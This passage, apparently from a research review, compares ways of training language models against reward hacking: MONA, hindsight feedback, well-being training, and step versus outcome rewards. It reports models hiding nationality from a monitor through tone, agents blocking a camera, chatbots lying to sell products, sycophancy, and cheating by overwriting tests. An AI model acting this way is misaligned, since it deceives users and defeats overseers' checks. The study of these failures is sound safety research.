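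The researchers gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose, for example, that thorough tests earn 0.09 and lead to a program score of 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and lead to a program score of 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests, by 1.08 to 0.69. MONA uses only the test score when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours the thorough tests, by 0.09 to 0.08.

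In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcast host Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, what would happen if trivial and broader tests scored the same. Lindner answered that training wouldn't push the model towards or away from trivial tests, so the result would depend on which kind it already tended to write. He thought the scoring model had probably favoured broader tests a little, despite its instructions. The team didn't run a version that scored correctness alone. MONA's success in this task may therefore depend on the overseer having a slight, unintended preference for broader tests.

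In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that referred to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to income and the English applicant as having very little money to spare. The monitor rarely penalised the summaries, yet the model's performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

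The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box. An agent that looked one step ahead did what the designers wanted, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often.

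The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera at a range of horizons. Lindner told Filan that the errors did far less harm than he had expected. He also accepted that random errors are a mild test. An overseer who consistently favoured steps that set up a hack would be a more serious problem.

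### Plans that the overseer can't recognise

MONA's main drawback is that the learner won't discover a good plan if the overseer can't see that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. A learner trained with MONA would probably not have found it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks MONA may lose less performance than this suggests. Lee and the commentators hadn't expected the move, but they took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to write one. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's value estimates as the approval, and seeing how much better than that amateur it becomes. Go is a good game for measuring MONA's performance loss because nobody disputes who won.

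The overseer could accept more plans by relying on better forecasts, but this can undo the protection. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the approval with a forecast. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the first step earned the reward that decision would have received. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints influenced the frozen copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hints would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the hack without understanding it.

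Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer's imagination could be enough to cause this problem. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest and approves because the book looks likely to sell well, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. When Filan raised this objection, Lindner agreed that such a policy could score highly but thought training was unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good result but not the bad means. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve, and one who foresees both will object. Better forecasting tools could still create the danger by helping an overseer who would have foreseen neither to foresee only the good result.

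MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks either, since the agent may take the first step for some other reason and then find the second step easy. Farquhar and colleagues give a related example with two paths. The upper path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path has rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't reliably make an agent less capable or less dangerous.

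Lindner said the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed to. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because people could still detect and fix most hacks. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

### Judging after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the opposite worry. A chatbot's advice changes what people expect as well as what they do, so training on their expectations can reward the chatbot for misleading them. The paper defines two ways of estimating how useful a conversation was:

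foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate world model

Here, s is the state of the world, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is the utility they can expect if they act on that state of mind. The conversation affects both values by influencing what the person does. But the world model makes its predictions without the conversation as input, so a chatbot can't raise the hindsight value by making the person too optimistic.

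Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but no television on sale has it. Buying a television that meets the need at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it lies and the customer is 95% sure that the television is suitable, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1 because the television is unsuitable.

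In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot could see the features of three products, and a customer who couldn't see them had one essential requirement. A suitable purchase was worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the results and chose between chatbots. It made this choice either immediately after the purchase or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

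| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Similar training on shopping alone also worsened performance on other tasks. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at recognising invented answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% after training with immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight feedback.

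The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product. The researchers used these return decisions to calculate the regret rate.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
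|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings barely differed, although one chatbot was far worse, which is strong evidence that immediate approval can miss serious harm. The evidence about how well people judge in hindsight is weaker, because the purchases were imaginary and the results appeared within minutes. Nobody had to remember the conversation weeks later or work out whether the chatbot was to blame.

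The chatbots were also small models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might resist learning to lie, or might lie more convincingly, and these experiments don't show which. The judges were the people the chatbot was deceiving, whereas an overseer with the product list could have caught the lie about the television without waiting for a result.

### What the simulated results leave out

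Using simulated results avoids the wait but makes the feedback depend on the simulator. The chatbot's own model did nearly as well as one ten times larger, but it only had to work out whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting the effects of career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

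A simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, the paper's limit on the error in comparing two policies is

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards that arrive after step 60 can add at most about 54 to the discounted total, which cannot exceed 100. Rewards that arrive after step 500 can add at most about 0.65.

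The simulation may also leave out results that matter. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A suitable one cost $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, which the customer bought. In hindsight, the racks were adjustable and the customer had no reason to complain, but the true utility was only 0.81 (770/950). The researchers explain that hindsight covered only the chosen product, so the chatbot could still gain by hiding the alternatives.

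In response to this work, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they regard flattery and similar faults as single-step hacking, and would rather fix them by giving overseers better help in judging each answer. They think using hindsight instead risks bringing back multi-step hacking, as the frozen copy did in the loan task.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

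According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to release the update because of the users' response.

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, including the new reward, changes to memory and fresher data, had looked helpful separately but may have caused the problem together. The company believes that the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift larger. It reports no comparison with a model trained without those ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

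The trial before the release measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so OpenAI was checking the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to earn. This weakness supports Liang and colleagues' distrust of users' immediate ratings. But the expert testers also judged the model before anyone knew the consequences, and their doubts were justified. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on users' approval than against judging early.

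### Outcomes that take weeks

OpenAI noticed this problem within days, but other effects of a chatbot may take much longer to appear. Users' well-being changes slowly and is hard to measure for millions of people, so developers train on plentiful substitutes such as approval and engagement. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being.

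The paper describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" may be reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. A person rating any single answer would have little reason to mark it down. MONA would have the same difficulty unless its overseer looked at the pattern across conversations.

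Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users about regret or progress days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and then, if the measures proved valid, to train them. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of this, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The paper also suggests three training signals, in rising order of cost:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
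- Train a value model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions to supply earlier rewards.
- Compare whole series of conversations by their later results, and prefer those that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

The first two are forms of surrogate prediction, so training on them could weaken their link to later well-being. Anderson and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping to pass a late reward back to earlier replies, but note that someone still has to specify the right reward.

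Critics of the plan object that follow-up answers would be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that the data should be minimal and voluntary, and that the current substitutes also affect people's lives without anyone checking the results. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't test a trained model. It also leaves open who would answer. People who stopped using the assistant after bad advice may ignore the survey, while those who have come to depend on it may answer favorably.

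### Who can influence the forecast, and who can tamper with the result

Each team has come close to testing the other's method. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is "basically MONA already", because it optimises one response at a time for people's approval. That kind of training taught the shopping chatbot to lie. The frozen copy in the loan task resembles hindsight simulation, and training with it taught the model to hide information from a monitor.

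Both failures can be explained without faulting the general method. The shopping chatbot's judges couldn't see the product list. The loan model's outcome score came from biased data, so a high score didn't reliably indicate a fair decision, even without any hints. Changing what the judges could see or how success was measured might have prevented either failure without changing when the judging took place.

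The timing of a judgement matters most when the learner can corrupt only the judgement made before the results or only the one made after. A sales chatbot can easily raise a customer's hopes for a television, but it can't add a feature the television lacks, so the customer should judge after the purchase. The overseer of the agent in the grid should instead judge each move in advance, because the agent can block the camera but can't persuade the overseer that doing so is useful.

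An agent that works alone for days may be able to mislead its overseer both before and after the results, because it writes the explanations the overseer relies on and may control the tests and records that later show whether the work succeeded. Whether the overseer judges before or after the results, they need some evidence that the agent can't tamper with, such as an independent inspection of a random sample of its work. Inspectors can use their findings to correct overseers who are too easily persuaded, while the agent still earns its reward from approval given at each step. This works only if the inspections catch the hacks. Otherwise, overseers would learn from them to approve the steps that lead to hacks.

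To compare the methods directly, researchers would need one task in which they can separately control how much the agent communicates to its overseer and whether it can alter the results. They could train agents on approval given before the results, after simulated results and after real ones, then measure each agent against a true reward that no judge had seen. Approval before the results should work worst when the agent can communicate freely but can't alter the results, and best when it can alter them but can't communicate. If this method does badly even when the overseer has full information and the agent communicates nothing, people's forecasts are too poor to train on. If agents still learn multi-step hacks when nobody judges by results, MONA's central claim is wrong.

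## Whether language models should be rewarded for each step or for the final result

MONA rewards each step that an overseer approves of, while most chatbot training rewards a complete answer. Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems or write software can likewise reward only the final result, which a program can often check, or they can also score the steps that lead to it.

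An outcome reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second neural network that judges the latest step given the problem and the reasoning so far. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, made this approach well known. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual view of the trade-off. Outcome rewards are hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't identify which steps helped. Process rewards can be used to find the helpful steps, but they come from a learned model that can be wrong.

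### How one score reaches every token

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a common way to train on outcome rewards. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it. Training then makes every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong attempt less likely, even if the token belongs to a good step.

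Giving every step the same credit for the whole attempt is right on average. A useful step appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so its total credit over many attempts is positive. But equal credit also causes noise, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. That share falls to 8% when the success rate is 1%, and to less than 1% when it is 0.1%.

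### From checking answers to training on step scores

Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark the steps of solutions written by a language model, and released the marks as the PRM800K dataset. A model trained on such marks is good at choosing between finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. It chose a correct answer for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

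Training on the scores is riskier, because the model can adapt to the scorer's mistakes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three main reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process.

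Later work gives some support to the second reason. Researchers can label a step automatically by continuing from it many times and counting how often the final answer is right. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

### Why adding up step scores fails

Suppose a process reward model gives each sound step a score of 0.9. A solution with five sound steps gets a total of 4.5, and one with ten gets 9, even if the extra five only restate the problem. A ten-step solution with one serious error, scored 0.1, still gets 8.2. Training a model to maximise the total therefore encourages longer solutions and does little to discourage errors.

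Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. The five-step and ten-step solutions then both get 0.9, and the solution with the error gets 0.1. People usually take the minimum too when they use process reward models to choose between answers, since one bad step can ruin a solution.

In strict form, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. PURE uses a smoother version, which first replaces each score rᵢ with

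rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, especially when the temperature T is small. If all the scores are equal, the total is simply that score, however many steps there are.

The next table shows a real attempt from this work that ended in a wrong answer. In the first three steps the model only discusses the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it. A step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, before any comparison with other attempts. The last column uses T = 1.

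| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discussion) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (discussion) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (discussion) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

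Summing the step rewards encourages the discussion and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Models trained this way learned to discuss problems without solving them. Using the smooth minimum of the step rewards instead makes every step less likely and penalizes the first error most.

### How well the minimum works

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. In the mixed version, the models got step scores on every problem but outcome rewards on only a tenth.

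| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome rewards only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only (minimum) | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores and some outcomes | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Summing the step scores made training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapse after only 25 updates, even when outcome rewards were included. By update 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below its starting level. Taking the minimum instead fixed this problem, and the versions with step scores needed about 30% as many updates as outcome rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. That figure doesn't include the compute needed to train and run the process reward model.

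The best result was Qwen2.5-Math-7B's five-point gain from the mixture over outcome rewards alone, but nearly all of it came from one benchmark. The model's score on AMC23 rose from 60% to 82.5%, while its average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.3% to about 46%. The other two models' gains were spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

The minimum also didn't permanently prevent reward hacking. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on step scores alone, the step reward rose after update 270 while correctness fell sharply. Models trained this way learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Every run that used step scores alone eventually showed reward hacking, and the accuracy figures above come from the best saved version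 of each model.

Another version compared each step's score with the average step score in other attempts. This penalised answers with more steps, so instead of padding, the model learned to write its whole answer as one step. The process reward model could then no longer judge the parts separately.

A smaller comparison also favours step rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model started at 33.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and reached 63.7% with process rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. Unlike in PURE, mixtures of the two were worse than process rewards alone. A mixture of 90% outcome and 10% process reward reached 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone. A little step information seems unlikely to do harm when a lot of it helped so much, so differences in scale or ordinary variation between runs may explain part of these results.

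### Paying for progress

Another way to stop padding is to reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem at the start, and three useful steps raise this to 50%, then 90%, then 100%. The steps earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Five extra steps that leave the chance at 50% earn nothing.

The total is 0.8, the final result minus the starting chance. The estimates in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so a correct answer earns 0.8 whatever steps led to it, and a wrong one earns −0.2.

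*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2025) recommends measuring the chance of success with a different model from the one in training, called a prover. A model that can recover from almost any mistake makes a poor prover because its chance of success is nearly the same after a bad step as after a good one. A model that always fails is also a poor prover, since its chance is the same after every step. The prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train, provided that its chance of success differs between good and bad steps and it doesn't work too differently from that model.

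Outcome reward models score only the finished answer. Compared with these models, progress scores made search among possible answers more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In training, they gave a sixfold gain in sample efficiency, but each sample takes more computation if a developer also has to estimate the chance of success after every step.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a method called MRT, which adds a progress bonus to the ordinary outcome reward. The bonus for a segment of reasoning is proportional to the final result minus the chance of success when the segment began. They report that MRT produced two to three times the improvement of outcome rewards alone, with about 1.5 times the token efficiency.

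Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHAPE* that a model could exploit this formula by deliberately making its position worse, then collecting a larger bonus for recovering. If the estimates were the model's true chances of success, it wouldn't gain from this on average. For example, after a segment cuts its chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the model succeeds 20% of the time, for a bonus of 0.2, and fails 80% of the time, for a bonus of −0.8. The average bonus is −0.6, which equals the drop in its chance of success.

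The loophole is more plausible if the estimate comes from interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. A model interrupted in the middle of a confused passage might get the answer wrong, even if it would very likely get it right when allowed to continue. It could then earn bonuses for raising the estimate without much improving its actual chance of success.

### Charging for length

SHAPE uses potentials to reward progress but also charges for length. It divides an attempt into segments at points where the model is unsure of its next token. At each boundary, it makes the model answer several times, in at most 16 tokens each, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. The advantage of segment k is

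Aₖ = R + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(next boundary) − Φ(this boundary)]

where R is the outcome reward and γₖ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 has a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. At a potential of 0.1, the same padding costs only 0.01. The model can therefore explore cheaply while it is lost, but pays more for continuing once it is close to an answer.

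Ai and colleagues want shorter answers, so they deliberately use a changing discount, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They prove a weaker guarantee instead. With a weight of 0.3 on the shaping term, any correct attempt earns more total reward than any wrong one, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one.

They trained three models and compared SHAPE with GRPO and MRT on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average accuracy, then average tokens per answer.

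| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE was about three points more accurate than GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens, while needing only 1.17 times the training resources. MRT also saved tokens but was slightly less accurate than GRPO on two of the three models, so these experiments don't reproduce its large gains. When Ai and colleagues let γₖ fall to 0.7, accuracy dropped badly because the model stopped reasoning too early. The main comparison doesn't include GRPO with a simple length penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the token saving depends on potentials.

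The researchers also tracked how often the estimated chance of success fell from one segment to the next. These drops became steadily less frequent with SHAPE, while MRT showed sudden increases in their frequency late in training. The increases are consistent with the suspected loophole, but unstable training could also cause them.

### Exploring with step rewards and learning from outcomes

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states that process rewards are safe in principle exactly when, in every situation, each action that is best for the total process reward is also among the best for the outcome. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but a score based only on the latest search result or error message may not, because earlier evidence can change which action is best.

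A developer who can't verify the condition can still use step rewards to find good attempts, then train the agent on those attempts using only their outcomes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *RSPO* with two versions of an agent. They train a copy of the main agent on step rewards for three updates and let it attempt some tasks. They then remove the step rewards from these attempts and store each attempt with its outcome. Next, they train the main agent for three updates on outcomes alone, taking one-eighth of each batch from the most successful stored attempts, and repeat the cycle.

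The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. GiGPO, another training algorithm, also assigns credit to individual turns.

| Algorithm | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop alone | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
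| GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model already produces a wide enough range of successful attempts by itself.

Training GRPO on the step rewards alone in WebShop steadily raised the average step reward, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. The same imperfect rewards that were useful for exploration were therefore harmful as a goal. Choosing stored attempts at random instead of preferring successes cut the success rate to 12.8%, since most early attempts were failures.

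The comparison doesn't use equal amounts of training. Each agent trained for 150 updates, but that excludes the copy's updates, which roughly double the total. In another test, which partly addresses this, the researchers trained the copy on outcomes instead of step rewards and kept everything else the same. The success rate with GRPO in WebShop was then 64.1% instead of 70.6%. The extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although both figures varied by more than four points between runs.

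### When the model almost never succeeds

Step rewards should help most when outcome rewards are almost always zero. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. In the version with step rewards, another language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution, and gave much more for later ones.

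Clay and colleagues started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions they had trained, one to give the right answer more often and the other to avoid it.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit helped the ordinary model greatly but hardly helped the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time. With the dense reward, the model trained away from the answer learned many of the intermediate steps and its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer in 128 attempts.

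These results don't show that dense rewards can teach a model something it could never do before, because the ordinary model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same problem, with milestones taken from the solution, so it may have learned only how to solve that equation. Developers rarely have such good milestones for an unsolved problem.

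In a simpler task, a model had to produce a particular film quotation. One model initially did so 0.5% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to only 10%, while a dense reward for how closely the text resembled the quotation raised it to nearly 50%. But when a model had already been trained to produce the quotation, the dense reward led to fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as an exact match. A dense reward may therefore be most useful early in training and hinder learning later.

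*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) combined outcome rewards with a denser reward in a task made up of successive matrix operations. The advantage over outcome rewards alone grew with the number of operations, as expected from the combination lock example.

### Outcome rewards can be gamed too

The case for outcome rewards depends on the checker, which tests only part of what developers want. A mathematics checker checks only the final answer, so a model can earn full reward for a lucky guess. A program can pass its tests and still fail in cases they leave out, or be too hard to maintain.

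In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores but kept outcome rewards on some problems. At update 361, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct. Rewarding these answers contributed to a collapse in accuracy by update 365. When the researchers gave no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

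Models from leading developers also game tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. If the reward is based on the test result, this cheating can earn the same reward as real success.

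Partial credit for passing tests doesn't seem to prevent cheating. Wong and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They compared a reward given only when the code passed every test with one proportional to the number of tests passed. Cheating took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the models ended up cheating about equally often. They think honest attempts received more reward with partial credit, so the first successful cheats stood out less from the group average. Partial credit still rewards the final program and not the reasoning behind it, so this result doesn't show whether judging each reasoning step would reduce cheating.

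### A fair comparison

To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same model on the same problems separately with outcome rewards, outcome rewards plus a simple length penalty, the minimum of step scores, progress rewards, and RSPO's separation of exploration from learning. Every method should get the same total compute, including what it takes to train the step scorer, estimate chances of success and run a second agent. If a method uses 1.17 times as much compute as GRPO, GRPO should get 17% more training. Human labels would need a separate limit, since compute can't directly replace them.

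The researchers should judge every model by scores that played no part in training. For programming, these could come from tests written after training and a review by experienced engineers. For mathematics, experts could check the answers and read a random sample of the arguments. Training should continue well past the best result, because PURE's reward hacking appeared only after hundreds of updates.

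The problems should range from ones the model solves half the time to ones it solves once in 10,000 attempts, and from a few steps to several hundred. If step rewards work better only on the rarely solved problems, developers should start training with them and then switch to outcome rewards. If outcome rewards work as well on all the problems when given the same compute, most of the reported advantage of step rewards comes from the extra compute. If the hidden scores fall sooner with learned step scores than with outcome rewards, DeepSeek was right to avoid learned step scores, at least from process reward models of that quality. If the hidden scores fall equally soon with both, developers would gain more from better checkers than from choosing between step and outcome rewards.
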